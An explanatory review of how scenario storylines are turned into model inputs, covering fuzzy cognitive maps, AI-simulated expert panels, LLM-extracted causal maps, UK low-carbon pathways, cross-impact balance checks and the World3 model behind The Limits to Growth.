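Modellers make most of their undocumented choices when they turn a storyline into model parameters. In *European Energy Vision 2060*, Barani, Löffler and colleagues (2025) try to link the two with a "Qualitative to Quantitative" matrix. They wrote four scenarios of Europe's energy system, starting from three uncertainties (society, innovation and geopolitics) with three possible developments each. The matrix breaks a broad phrase such as "moderate innovation" into specific statements about, for example, the cost and availability of onshore wind turbines in each scenario.

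The team then searched the literature for values and used the matrix to choose among them. "Go RES", the optimistic scenario, has the fastest innovation, so the team gave it capital costs from the low end of the published range. For energy demand, they extended historical trends from 2018 and adjusted them up or down according to the matrix. Where the literature was limited, as with fossil fuel prices towards 2060, they consulted other models or experts. They also published the data set with its references.

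This makes the choices easier to trace, but the numbers still depend on which studies the team found, and the range of published costs may reflect errors the studies share. Barani and colleagues call the method only partly systematic. They have published numbers for two of the four scenarios, Go RES and "REPowerEU++", in which Europe seeks energy independence. In 2030, renewables supply 78 per cent of electricity in Go RES and 67 per cent in REPowerEU++. By 2050, they supply 98 per cent in both.

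Both scenarios aim for ambitious climate targets, and the paper describes Europe's climate law as having more impact in an energy model than any other factor it discusses, so the stories differ mostly in the speed of change. Testing the matrix with "EU Trinity", in which governments quarrel and the public doesn't care, would reveal more about it, because indifference and distrust are harder to turn into parameters than falling turbine costs. That scenario has no published numbers yet. A second team could also fill in the matrix from the same four stories to see how much its numbers differed.

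### Simulated experts

Expert workshops are costly, and a few confident people can dominate them. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) replace the people with a large language model, an AI system that produces text. In their trial on Germany's energy transition to 2050, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview played five experts, one each on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the wider world.

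The simulated panel chose 15 factors, each with three possible states such as low, medium and high. It then scored, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of every other factor. That takes 1,890 scores, which helps explain why human panels usually work with fewer factors. A combination of states is consistent if each factor is in the state that the others support most. A program used the scores to simulate many paths in five-year steps, and a simulated stakeholder panel picked one. Another simulated panel then turned that path into model inputs such as energy demand and carbon prices.

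Ross and Ross add random shocks to the scores to see whether the scenarios still hold, and vary the scores more where the panel reported low confidence. They also keep the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so that readers can follow the stated reason for each decision. They acknowledge that a consistent set of states may not make a coherent story, and that the final numbers depend on the panel's earlier choices.

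Neither check can show whether real specialists would give similar scores or whether the resulting carbon prices are sensible. The shocks only test whether the result is sensitive to the scores. The transcripts contain arguments the model wrote, which may not be what determined its answers. One model also plays all five experts, so they probably share its blind spots, and they disagree partly because they were told to argue and not to agree too quickly. Ross and Ross suggest that a different model could play each expert and that people could step in at any stage.

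Researchers could test such a panel by giving it a storyline that a human workshop has already quantified, such as one from SCENES, and comparing the two sets of numbers. The model's training data may include published results, so a workshop whose results are not yet published would make a better test.

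## What do fuzzy cognitive maps add between stories and models?

Fuzzy sets turn each phrase of a storyline into a number but leave out the links between phrases, which make up most of the story. For example, farmers save water, so they plant another field, so the river falls. A fuzzy cognitive map records these links by drawing each concept as a box and each influence as an arrow, weighted for strength and direction. Modellers can then run the map as a small simulation.

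The political scientist Robert Axelrod used cognitive maps in the 1970s to represent what people believe about a system. The engineer Bart Kosko turned them into fuzzy cognitive maps in 1986. "Fuzzy" here means that a cause can be partial, so the maps don't need the overlapping ranges that fuzzy sets use. According to *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026), Kosko's first published map was about peace in the Middle East, and he based it on his reading of a 1982 newspaper column by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state.

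### The update rule

Every concept has a value, and every arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. With a positive weight, the second concept rises when the first rises. With a negative weight, it falls. In each round, one rule recalculates all the values at once:

x_j(t+1) = f( Σ_i x_i(t) × w_ij )

Here x_i(t) is the value of concept i in round t, and w_ij is the weight on the arrow from concept i to concept j. The squashing function f keeps the result within fixed limits. Some modellers leave f out, which makes the rule linear. They hold a driver steady by giving it an arrow to itself with a weight of 1.

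The rounds continue until the values stop changing, and these final values are the map's resting state. Some maps never reach a resting state, and their values may instead grow without limit or repeat the same cycle forever.

### A map of the town's river

A map of three concepts (drip irrigation, irrigated land and river water) is enough to test the farmer's warning in the invented town. Irrigated land and river water start at 0, meaning today's level, and drip irrigation stays at 1.

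- Drip irrigation raises the river (+0.4), because each hectare needs less water.
- Drip irrigation raises the amount of irrigated land (+0.8), because farmers plant more with the water they save.
- More irrigated land lowers the river (−0.8).
- A fuller river raises the amount of irrigated land (+0.5), and a low river reduces it.

With the linear rule, each round takes two lines of arithmetic:

land = 0.8 × drip + 0.5 × river

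river = 0.4 × drip − 0.8 × land

The values on the right come from the previous round. In round 2, for example, land is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, and the river is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.24. Suppose a council that caps new fields is added to the storyline, so the weight from drip irrigation to land drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and everything else stays the same.

| Round | Land, no cap | River, no cap | Land, cap | River, cap |
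|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.68 | −0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.73 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Resting state | 0.71 | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The river ends up lower than today without the cap and higher with it. After one round the river is the same in both stories, so anyone who considered only the direct effect of drip irrigation would miss the difference. The outcome for the river reverses when the weight on that arrow crosses 0.5, so residents who disagree over whether to write 0.4 or 0.6 are disagreeing about whether the river rises or falls.

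### Kok's map of the Amazon

Kok (2009), in *The potential of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for semi-quantitative scenario development*, proposed adding such maps to story-and-simulation. He had noticed that the Sustainability First storyline in Global Environment Outlook 4 describes a society whose whole system of values has changed, but the modellers had calibrated their models on present-day society. He thought global models tend to produce variations on business as usual even when the stories describe radically different futures. A map can follow a story more closely because the people who wrote the story can draw the map.

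Kok's example is deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. He drew the map himself from published research, without stakeholders, and presented it as an illustration. Some of its twelve concepts concern places, such as roads, protected areas, rainfall and land speculation, and others concern markets, such as exports, profitability and population growth. "Agricultural expansion" stands for deforestation. He left out slow processes such as soil degradation and vague ones such as consumer behaviour, as well as logging and mining.

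To set the weights, he sorted the links into strong, medium and weak, ranked them within each group and gave them values from 0.2 to 0.9. He gave the link from exports to demand for farm products a weight of 0.9. The link from roads to forest access got 0.8, because about a fifth of the land beside roads is too steep, too wet or otherwise out of reach. He then adjusted a few weights so that the map would settle, assuming that the real system is near equilibrium. For example, he cut the weight of rainfall's effect on forest access from 0.4 to 0.2.

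| Run | Agricultural expansion at rest |
|---|---|
| Current situation | 1.4 |
| Fewer new roads | 0.6 |
| Restricted exports | 0.5 |
| Several policies together, fading over time | −0.9 |

Restricting exports slows deforestation but doesn't stop it, because demand within Brazil keeps driving it. Limiting roads pushes expansion below zero in the first five rounds, but it then recovers. The trend reverses only when limits on roads, exports and land speculation are combined with more protected areas, and the reversal lasts after the policies fade. Kok compares this to pushing a ball out of one cup and into another. He concludes that strong, short-lived measures could lead to a lasting reduction in deforestation.

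The way he built the map explains much of that result. Only the policies have arrows pointing to exports, and exports keep their last value unless a policy changes it. So a brief policy that lowers exports lowers them for good, because the map has no arrow for foreign buyers coming back. The published end values fit this explanation. When exports settle at 0.5, 0 and about −0.7, agricultural expansion settles at 1.4, 0.5 and −0.9, which is almost a straight line. The lasting change therefore seems to come from exports alone, and the measures on roads, speculation and parks have no effect once they fade. The map also doesn't have two stable states, because under a linear rule the resting state moves in proportion to its drivers. A reader can work all this out by hand, which is hard to do with a large land-use model.

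Kok also compared his runs with three existing models. In one of them, protecting parks slightly reduces deforestation. In his map, it raises deforestation from 1.4 to 1.6 because less available land leads to more intensive farming, which raises land prices and attracts speculators, who clear forest. The map can't show that this happens in Brazil, but it includes a possibility that the other model left out. Two of the three models dealt mainly with the effects of roads, even though one of those two had storylines that described better governance and law enforcement.

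He concluded cautiously that maps could help storytellers notice feedbacks and make their understanding of the system explicit, and that a group could revise its story and map several times in a few meetings. But in the worst case, a map could be less flexible than a story and still not numerical enough to use in a model. He also warned that stakeholders need some grasp of system dynamics to draw a map, which would exclude laypeople and "freethinkers", who can be valuable when a group drafts a storyline.

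### What the numbers mean

The map's values are relative. A land value of 0.71 means more land than a value of 0.29, but neither is a number of hectares, so the town's engineer can't put them into the water equation. Kok suggests comparing the map's values with proportional changes in a model's variables, which gives a rough check on direction and size.

The rounds don't correspond to calendar time either. In the uncapped story the river is lowest in round 3, which could mean next summer or 2035. Kok thought this was probably the method's weakest point. A partial remedy is to include only processes that work at about the same speed, which is why he left soil degradation out of his map.

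The weights in these maps are usually opinions. Jetter and Kok (2014), in *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for futures studies*, suggest that using many different sources partly addresses this, because a map then doesn't depend on a few experts. Based on a literature review and their own projects, they find the maps highly suitable for studying the future because they combine words with numbers, let causes interact and make hidden assumptions explicit. Even so, futures researchers have been slow to adopt the maps and the more rigorous practices developed in other fields.

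Maps are easy to combine, because averaging their weights gives another map, but the average can hide an important disagreement. If half the residents put 0.8 on the arrow from drip irrigation to land and the other half put 0.2, the average is 0.5, and the combined map shows the river staying as it is today, which none of the residents expected. *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026) proposes measuring how far each expert's result departs from the combined one, then damping or amplifying the large departures. Someone still has to decide whether an outlying expert is mistaken or is the only one who understands the river.

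Maps that differ only in details can also lead to fundamentally different futures. *Mapping future changes in livelihood security and environmental sustainability* reports this for maps from groups of small farmers in the Brazilian state of Pará, where the futures differed depending on how each group made its living.

Few readers of a scenario would think to question a technical choice like the squashing function. The table below gives the river's resting value in the town under three versions of the rule, with drip irrigation held at 1 wherever it is present.

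| Squashing function | No drip irrigation | Drip, no cap | Drip, cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, from −1 to 1 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.17 |
| Logistic, from 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

With the logistic curve, drip irrigation raises the river even without a cap, so the map no longer reproduces the farmer's warning, even though the weights are the same. The logistic curve passes on at most a quarter of any change. The effect of the saved water passes through the curve once before reaching the river, while the effect of the new fields passes through it twice and so shrinks more.

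Nápoles (2024) criticises the function for imposing an arbitrary nonlinearity and often driving values towards its limits. Some maps also have only one resting state, so they end in the same place whatever the starting values. For these maps, *Fuzzy cognitive maps a business intelligence discussion* (2019) recommends looking at how many rounds they take to settle. A team publishing a scenario could at least run the map with two functions and report whether the story holds under both.

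### Maps drawn by language models

Drawing a map from documents by hand takes time, so researchers have tried using large language models instead, but the results are hard to score. For *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence*, Berijanian, Dork and colleagues (2024) marked up the causal links in 318 short passages about people and their environment, then had small models of the time extract the links. On a subset of passages, people compared rival sets of links in pairs. The usual score, which counts exact matches with a reference answer, had almost no relation to their preferences (a correlation of 0.016). Scores that allowed different wording and gave credit for partly correct links did better, but the best correlation was only 0.415. In some cases the model's links were better than the human ones, but an exact-match score would count those better links as errors.

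High scores mostly come from simpler tests. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) tested 11 language models on turning text into causal diagrams, and OpenAI's o1 scored 100 per cent. *BEAMS* (2026) explains that in such tests a program invents nonsense nouns and writes plain sentences linking them, so that each text has one correct diagram and the model can't rely on prior knowledge. The sentences contain no complicated grammar and no correlations that could be mistaken for causes, while storylines and policy reports contain plenty of both. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, also point out that one text can support several valid causal diagrams.

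*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) used 53 tests of diagrams whose links have signs but no weights. The eight commercial models in the ranking passed between 75 and 89 per cent of them. They did best at translating a passage into a diagram, and three passed all 24 tests of this skill. When the instructions set a maximum number of links, commercial models invented extra ones 33 per cent of the time. Newer models probably do better, but an invented link is a serious error in a map because a single link can reverse the outcome.

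Full maps also need weights. Panda and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro list the nouns in a text, keep those that can rise or fall, and then look for a causal link between every pair, quoting the text as evidence. Gemini chose each link's weight based on the verb in the text. From one paragraph about AI systems that spread false information and then train on it, Gemini drew a map with 5 concepts and 6 arrows, and a person drew one with 4 concepts and 5 arrows. Both maps settled into the same two-step cycle on the concepts they shared. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one paragraph and one person's map.

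Longer texts leave more room for interpretation. Given the same instructions and a whole newspaper article by Kissinger and two co-authors, Gemini extracted 15 concepts and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracted 20. Gemini's map went through a four-step cycle in which generative AI spreads in waves. An equal mixture of the two maps had a two-step cycle that alternated between human knowledge and human understanding. The future implied by the article therefore depended partly on which model turned it into a map.

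Describing a map in natural-sounding prose may lose some of its links. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2025), in *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent*, had Gemini describe a published map of clinical depression, with 14 concepts and 180 arrows, and then rebuild the map from the description. A stilted description of 824 words preserved 178 arrows. After Gemini rewrote the text to sound natural, only 89 arrows survived, though these included most of the strong links, and three concepts came back reversed, with "loss of appetite" becoming "appetite". Storylines are meant to read naturally, so a map extracted from one probably lacks many of the weaker links its writers had in mind. The writers should check the map before anyone runs it.

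Language models can also help replace opinion with data. Kafantaris (2026), in *LLM for the development of FCM*, used one to score 1,505 hotel reviews on points such as staff, noise and value, then trained a map to predict guests' satisfaction. The map explained about 80 per cent of the variation in reviews it had not seen, although standard machine-learning methods predicted better. Its weights come from thousands of judgements by people who had stayed in the hotels, and no such data exist yet for the town of 2040.

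## What happens when the story and the model disagree?

The residents of the invented town ran into one contradiction, between the farms they wanted and the water in their river. A storyline about a whole country's electricity can contain many more. Between 2008 and 2016, a consortium of British universities worked on three storylines about how the UK could reach a low-carbon power supply by 2050. The law required the UK to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 80 per cent below their 1990 level by the same year (Chilvers, Foxon and colleagues, 2017, *Realising transition pathways for a more electric, low-carbon energy system*).

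The storylines differ in who runs the energy system. In "Market Rules", large companies run it with little government interference. In "Thousand Flowers", households, community groups and councils take over much of the work, and small local generators meet half of demand. In "Central Co-ordination", the government sets up a Strategic Energy Authority. It pushes for wind farms, nuclear plants, and coal and gas plants with carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide and buries it.

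### One storyline and six models

Trutnevyte and colleagues (2014), in *Linking a storyline with multiple models*, tested the Central Co-ordination storyline with six models of the power system and two appraisal techniques. They translated the storyline into a shared set of targets, so that every model started from the same interpretation. Then they made a "landscape of models", a map of the timescale, area and discipline each model covers. Finally, they compared the storyline's targets with the results.

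Many of the targets failed. The storyline relied too heavily on energy saving, wave power and tidal power, and it treated carbon capture and storage as harder to replace than the models suggested. It also understated the difficulty of matching supply to demand, the need for back-up plants, and the roles of nuclear power and cables to the rest of Europe.

*Reconciling qualitative storylines and quantitative descriptions* (Robertson, O'Grady and colleagues, 2017) later reported the consortium's first set of numbers for this storyline. Annual electricity demand rises from 350.5 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2008 to 409.5 TWh in 2050, when wind farms generate about 116 TWh, or 28 per cent of demand. After 2035 only one gas plant without CCS stays open, to help with the winter peak. Supply can match demand over a whole year and still fall short on a calm January evening.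 Storylines describe change over years and decades, so their writers can easily overlook such a shortfall.

Electricity demand grows by 17 per cent in Central Co-ordination and by 46 per cent in Market Rules, a difference of about 100 TWh in 2050. This difference depends partly on how much the government improves the efficiency of homes and products. If energy savings fall short, the country needs more power stations than the storyline includes.

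The result for nuclear power is harder to interpret. In the consortium's first estimates, nuclear output already tripled to 146 TWh. A model that chooses power stations by cost might produce an even higher figure, but it can't show whether people will accept another reactor nearby. Trutnevyte and colleagues still value the storyline for what it conveys about governance and the choices of the main actors. They conclude that researchers need to link storylines and models iteratively.

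### What the consortium changed

Robertson and colleagues describe how the consortium did this for all three pathways. Researchers picked out numbers and phrases such as "high rate of deployment" from each storyline, turned them into estimates of supply and demand for every fifth year, and matched the annual totals. They ran each pathway through an hourly model called FESA, using British weather from 2001, and adjusted the power stations until supply always covered demand. Finally, they used other models, workshops and outside experts to look for problems to correct in the next version.

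| Problem in version 1 | What the team did for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Some plants generated more than is technically possible | Lowered the output of each plant and added plants |
| People were installing solar panels faster than the assumed maximum | Raised solar growth in Market Rules and Thousand Flowers, and slowed offshore wind |
| The supply and demand teams had counted combined heat and power plants in different ways | Recalculated small units from heat demand, included more industrial plants and rebalanced the gas plants |
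| The demand figures left out grid losses | Added losses and the electricity that pumped storage uses |

Combined heat and power plants produce both electricity and useful heat, so they belong to both supply and demand. The supply and demand teams each thought they had accounted for the plants, and nothing looked wrong from outside. The contradiction was between the supply and demand figures, and no storyline would have revealed it.

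The solar figures changed most. In version 1 of Market Rules, solar panels generate 0.18 TWh in 2050. In version 2, they generate 1.72 TWh in 2015, more than nine times as much and 35 years earlier. The researchers had set the original limit on installation in 2008 and 2009, before government payments for small generators set off a boom. Version 2 has a new ceiling, with solar output flat at 4.14 TWh from 2025 to 2050. The team chose not to update much else, because they would never finish a pathway if they revised it after every change in the news.

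The hourly model also gave a result that annual totals would have hidden. By 2050, Thousand Flowers wastes up to 22 gigawatts of power, and 3.36 TWh over the year, because the system has too little storage and too few cables to other countries. Market Rules wastes 1 gigawatt for a single hour. The team kept Thousand Flowers anyway, and argued that engineers starting from the technology would never have arrived at it. However, FESA uses weather from 2001 only, which makes it a weak test of a system that depends on wind, since other years could have longer calm spells.

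The consortium never changed the storylines, because it saw no need to. In the two versions that the paper compares in detail, the team resolved every disagreement by changing numbers. Final demand stayed the same in both, although Trutnevyte and colleagues had found that Central Co-ordination overestimated energy savings. Robertson and colleagues count that study among the investigations that informed later versions. The consortium completed three rounds, the number the CLIMSAVE researchers preferred, and the third may have dealt with demand.

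Some researchers also had a qualitative worry, that Thousand Flowers placed too much of the burden of running the system on households. The consortium's studies found that people can change their habits, but that the pathway as a whole needs a shift in social attitudes. A model that balances the grid every hour can't show whether that shift will happen.

### Five responses and their risks

In the invented town, the storyline with drip irrigation needs 0.3 million cubic metres more water than the river can supply. A team that finds a contradiction like this can change the story, the inputs or the model, add another model, or publish the conflict as it stands.

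| Response | In the town | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the story | Residents settle for 1,500 hectares | The story loses whatever the model can't calculate |
| Change the inputs | The engineer assumes that drip irrigation saves 30 per cent of the water, up from 20 | Someone adjusts a convenient number until the conflict disappears |
| Change the model | The engineer makes irrigated land depend on spare water | The new equations may simply repeat the story |
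| Add a model | The council pays for a groundwater model | Both models may rely on the same doubtful data |
| Publish the conflict | The report prints the storyline beside the shortage | Readers choose the half they prefer |

Changing the model's inputs is the easiest response and the hardest for an outsider to notice. Setting the saving at 30 per cent turns the town's shortage into a surplus of about 0.6 million cubic metres without changing the story. The consortium guarded against this by tracing each problem to the assumption behind it and requiring evidence for each revision before a working group approved it.

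Modellers can also add constraints until a model reproduces the story, but the model then illustrates the story and no longer tests it. Changing the equations is more useful when the story contains a mechanism that the model lacks, such as people using saved water to plant another field, as the farmer pointed out.

Adding models helps most where their subjects overlap, because researchers can then compare their results. Mapping what each model covers also shows which questions none of them covers. But the six British models shared a single set of targets, which made their results comparable and also passed any mistake in the targets on to all six.

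People who change the story usually treat the model as a neutral test of what is feasible. *In Search of Complementarity* (Copeland, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes a European project called Pathways in which models performed "feasibility checks" on qualitative research. But a model depends on the assumptions of the people who built it. The original limit on British solar power was an assumption about how fast people would install panels, though it looked like a fact about the energy system, and it soon proved wrong. If the town's council had rejected a storyline because of a limit like that, it would have ruled out a possible future because of somebody's guess.

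The Tyndall Centre's *Lessons from two decades of energy scenario development* (2026) suggests that such mistakes may follow a pattern. It analyses a workshop on past energy scenarios, and its themes include institutions' bias towards the status quo, too much faith in CCS and too little in renewables. These are the participants' views and don't measure how often the errors occurred, though the solar figures fit them. In the study by Trutnevyte and colleagues, however, the storyline relied too heavily on CCS and the models corrected it.

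Some of a model's limits deserve more trust than others. A power station can't run for more than 8,760 hours in a non-leap year, and a town can't use the same water twice. A limit on how fast people buy solar panels or change their diets is a judgement about behaviour, and the storyline's writers may know as much about that as the modellers. A report could state which kind of limit a story conflicts with, to help readers decide whether to revise the story.

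The choice of number also affects whether a story and a model disagree. Copeland and colleagues asked eight experts to estimate annual electricity demand in futures described in words. One expert from the energy industry objected that the exercise left out peak demand, which determines how much companies must invest in the grid to support electric cars and heat pumps. On one question, the highest central estimate was nearly twice the lowest, so a storyline that conflicts with one expert's figure may agree with another's.

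Publishing the conflict makes clear that it is unresolved. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, notes that some researchers see contradictions as signs of a system about to change, so a team that removes every one may end up with futures that are too stable. This is a reason to keep a contradiction between, say, old laws and new technology, but not a water shortage that nobody in the story has noticed.

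### Contradictions inside the story

A story can also contradict itself, and it doesn't always take a power-system model to see the problem. One of Copeland's experts considered a narrative in which communities produce more of their goods locally. The expert reasoned that this could bring factories back from abroad and concluded that localism is "very carbon intensive".

Cross-impact balance analysis, the scoring method that Ross and Ross gave their simulated experts, searches for such problems systematically. Under this method, a story is consistent if each factor is in the state that the other factors support most.

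Suppose the town's storyline says that farmers install drip irrigation, irrigated land expands, and the river stays healthy. The residents score the influences on the river like this:

| What the story assumes | Healthy river | Low river |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers install drip irrigation | +1 | −1 |
| Irrigated land expands | −3 | +3 |
| Total | −2 | +2 |

The assumptions support a low river, so the story contradicts itself. If land stayed steady and had no effect on the river, the totals would be +1 and −1, and a healthy river would fit. But drip irrigation encourages farmers to expand (+2), so steady land doesn't fit either unless the council caps new fields (−3). The check shows the residents that their story needs to include this cap. It only tests whether the parts of a story support each other, while a fuzzy cognitive map follows values from round to round.

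A computer can check every combination of factors, including those nobody thought to write about. The factors in Ross and Ross's trial can combine in about 14 million ways.

In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied the method to the four main storylines in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). The IPCC writing team had relied on its own judgement about which assumptions belonged together. For example, it used the same low population projection for two storylines because it considered the projection consistent with both. Schweizer and Kriegler reconstructed the storylines' assumptions about how the factors influence each other, then scored each storyline for internal consistency. The scores varied widely.

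The search through other combinations showed that SRES underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development. The A1 family, a world of rapidly rising incomes, did include a fossil-intensive group, and some of its paths followed IPCC descriptions of countries that rely on abundant domestic coal. But the gap matters to anyone who takes a few storylines as a fair sample of the possibilities. Kosow reports that Schweizer and Kriegler also found several fully consistent combinations that had no counterpart in SRES.

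The scores don't show which storylines are better. They depend on judgements about influence, which Schweizer and Kriegler had to infer from finished texts, so a low score may reflect a weak story or an incomplete reconstruction. Judgements based on today's society may also lower the score of a story about a society that works differently. The IPCC gave its scenarios no probabilities, and ranking them by consistency doesn't provide any, because a consistent future isn't necessarily a likely one.

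### Consistency and traceability

Consistency is valuable in scenario work partly because nobody can test a scenario of 2050 against observations. Kosow describes consistency as a substitute for that test, and traceability as a substitute for having taken part in building the scenario. She divides each into four parts. Consistency can hold within a scenario, across a set of scenarios, between the words and the numbers, and between the models of the world behind the words and the numbers. To trace a scenario, a user finds out what its authors assumed about each factor, how they thought the factors interact, why they combined them as they did, and why they chose these scenarios rather than others.

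She applied these tests to two projects that combined cross-impact balances with simulation. One prepared input data for a group of environmental models of Germany in 2030. The other developed water management scenarios for Lima, Peru, up to 2040. She interviewed 32 people, read the projects' documents and scored each part from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest).

| Test | Germany 2030 | Lima 2040 |
|---|---|---|
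| Consistency within each scenario | 6 | 5 |
| Consistency across the set | 6 | 4 |
| Consistency between words and numbers | Did not apply | 4 |
| Consistency between underlying models | Never systematically compared | 2 |
| Tracing assumptions about each factor | 5 | 5 |
| Tracing how factors interact | 2 for outsiders, 6 for method experts | 2 for outsiders, 6 for method experts |
| Tracing why each scenario combines what it does | 3 for outsiders, 6 for method experts | 3 for outsiders, 6 for method experts |
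| Tracing the choice of scenarios | 3, experts only | 1, experts inside the project only |

The scores are Kosow's own assessments of two cases, but they show how a method can do well on one criterion and poorly on another. The scoring procedure makes scenarios consistent almost automatically if people use it correctly, but it is hard to understand, and even members of the scenario groups had only a rough grasp of it. When the teams rewrote the results as storylines and input data, the assumptions about how factors interact were no longer visible, so outside readers could not see why the scenarios were consistent.

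The Lima scores also show that the model's inputs and results broadly matched the storylines, even though the storylines and the simulator made different assumptions about how the water system works. The same could happen in the invented town if the engineer and the residents both expected 1,500 hectares of irrigated land, the engineer because the river sets the limit and the residents because the council does. If the council then lifted its cap, the residents would expect more irrigated land and the engineer would not.

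Neither project fully matched the model behind its words to the model behind its numbers. Kosow thinks doing so would require explicitly comparing the two models and possibly changing both. It would also require traceability, because people need to see both sets of assumptions to compare them.

Near the end of the work in Lima, the team knowingly gave up the consistent structure for one of the four scenarios to keep the scenario group's support. This lowered the consistency scores, but it may have been a sensible trade for futures that the group would stand behind. If the team had published what the group wanted and which influences the change overrode, outsiders could have judged that choice.

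## What does The Limits to Growth show about a model that supplies the story?

The teams in Britain and Lima had storylines that model results could contradict. For *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) simulated the world under different assumptions and wrote their account of the future from the graphs, so they had no separate story to compare with the model's results.

The model behind *The Limits to Growth* grew out of one by Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Forrester had developed system dynamics, which simulates a company, a city or an economy as stocks, flows and feedback loops. In 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, officials and business people worried about global problems. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (Hayes, 2012) reports that Forrester sketched a model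 of the world on the flight home. This became World2, which he published in 1971. His former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built its successor, World3, for the club. The team's book sold ten million copies.

### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 covers the years 1900 to 2100 and has five linked sectors: population, industry, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It tracks stocks such as people, factories and farmland, and updates each one by the same rule:

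new stock = old stock + inflow − outflow

Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make the machines for still more factories. The other sectors limit this growth because industry uses up resources, industry and farming both pollute, and pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests.

The "standard run" assumes that people's values and the workings of the economy stay much as they were over the previous hundred years. It also assumes that the world had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use, an assumption the team considered optimistic. As mines run down, industry has to use more of its capital to extract the same amount.

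In a made-up example, an economy has 100 units of capital. Every three units not used to extract resources produce one unit of output a year. Each year, a quarter of the output becomes new capital, and a twentieth of the capital wears out.

| Capital used for extraction | Output | New capital | Worn-out capital | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.7 | 7.9 | 5.0 | +2.9 |
| 40% | 20.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
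| 60% | 13.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −1.7 |

Above 40 per cent, industry shrinks. In the standard run, farms and hospitals decline with it, because they depend on its fertiliser, machinery and energy. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls when shortages of food and health care push up the death rate. Herrington (2022), who later compared the model with data, explains that "collapse" means that later generations are much worse off, not that humanity dies out.

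In The Limits to Growth, delays cause growth to end in collapse when it meets a limit. Children take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and some pollutants take up to twenty years to make people ill. When growth is fast, population and industry pass the limit before its effects are strong enough to stop them. Without those delays, growth could level off smoothly.

### From runs to stories

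The team then removed one limit after another to see what would happen. The table shows ten of the book's twelve runs.

| What the team changed | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard run) | Resources run short |
| Doubled the stock of resources | Pollution ends growth |
| Also cut the resources needed per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution ends growth |
| Also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter | Food runs short |
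| Also doubled harvests per hectare | Pollution ends growth |
| Added perfect birth control instead of larger harvests | Food runs short about 20 years later |
| Added both | Soil erosion, scarce resources and pollution end growth together |
| Held population steady from 1975 and industrial capital from 1990, with cleaner and thriftier industry | Population and living standards stay stable |
| Replaced the strict controls with two-child families and steady output per person from 1975 | Stable, but with more people and lower living standards |
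| Delayed those gentler policies until 2000 | More pollution and severely depleted resources |

Doubling the resources makes little difference because use grows exponentially. If use grows by a fraction r each year, a stock that would last s years at today's rate lasts only

T = ln(1 + r × s) / r

years. At 4 per cent growth, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years and a 500-year supply about 76, so the second 250 years' worth buys 16 years.

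The results for technology depend heavily on how the team modelled it. In these runs, pollution per unit of industrial output drops once, in 1975, to a quarter of its previous level. If output then grows by 5 per cent a year, it quadruples in about 28 years, and total pollution returns to its level before the drop. If pollution per unit of output instead fell every year as fast as industry grew, total industrial pollution would not rise. The team could fairly have called such steady improvement unrealistic, but the model didn't show that it was.

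For the stable runs, the team first described the world they wanted, one that could last without sudden collapse and meet everyone's basic material needs, and then looked for assumptions that would produce it. They acknowledged that calling one run "better" than another brings in the modellers' own values.

The runs therefore gave the book two main stories: growth followed by collapse, and a deliberate halt followed by stability. Both stories have causes and an order of events, but hardly any actors. World3 has no countries, politics or wars, and it combines all long-lived pollutants into one quantity and all minerals and fuels into another. It also assumes that people go on behaving as they did during growth, which the team thought would be false once a collapse began. They wrote that the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends, which excludes the collapse that made the book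 famous.

### What the critics attacked

According to Hecox, in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, the first reaction came mainly from the popular press, which concentrated on the predictions of collapse. The most detailed academic reply came from Cole, Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex, who examined World3 sector by sector in *Thinking about the future* (1973), also published as *Models of Doom*. They argued that changes in social values could significantly alter growth and that the MIT team had left these changes out. They agreed, however, that the problem was urgent and that dealing with physical limits would take radical political and social change.

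Julien and Freeman (1974), two of the group, also objected in *Malthus in, Malthus out?* that the model had too many constants, used some doubtful historical data and assumed delays that were too long. The objection about delays is probably the most important. Hayes mentions another complaint, that nobody needs a computer to show that exponential growth must end. But World3 also shows growth overshooting and then crashing, and that result depends on the delays.

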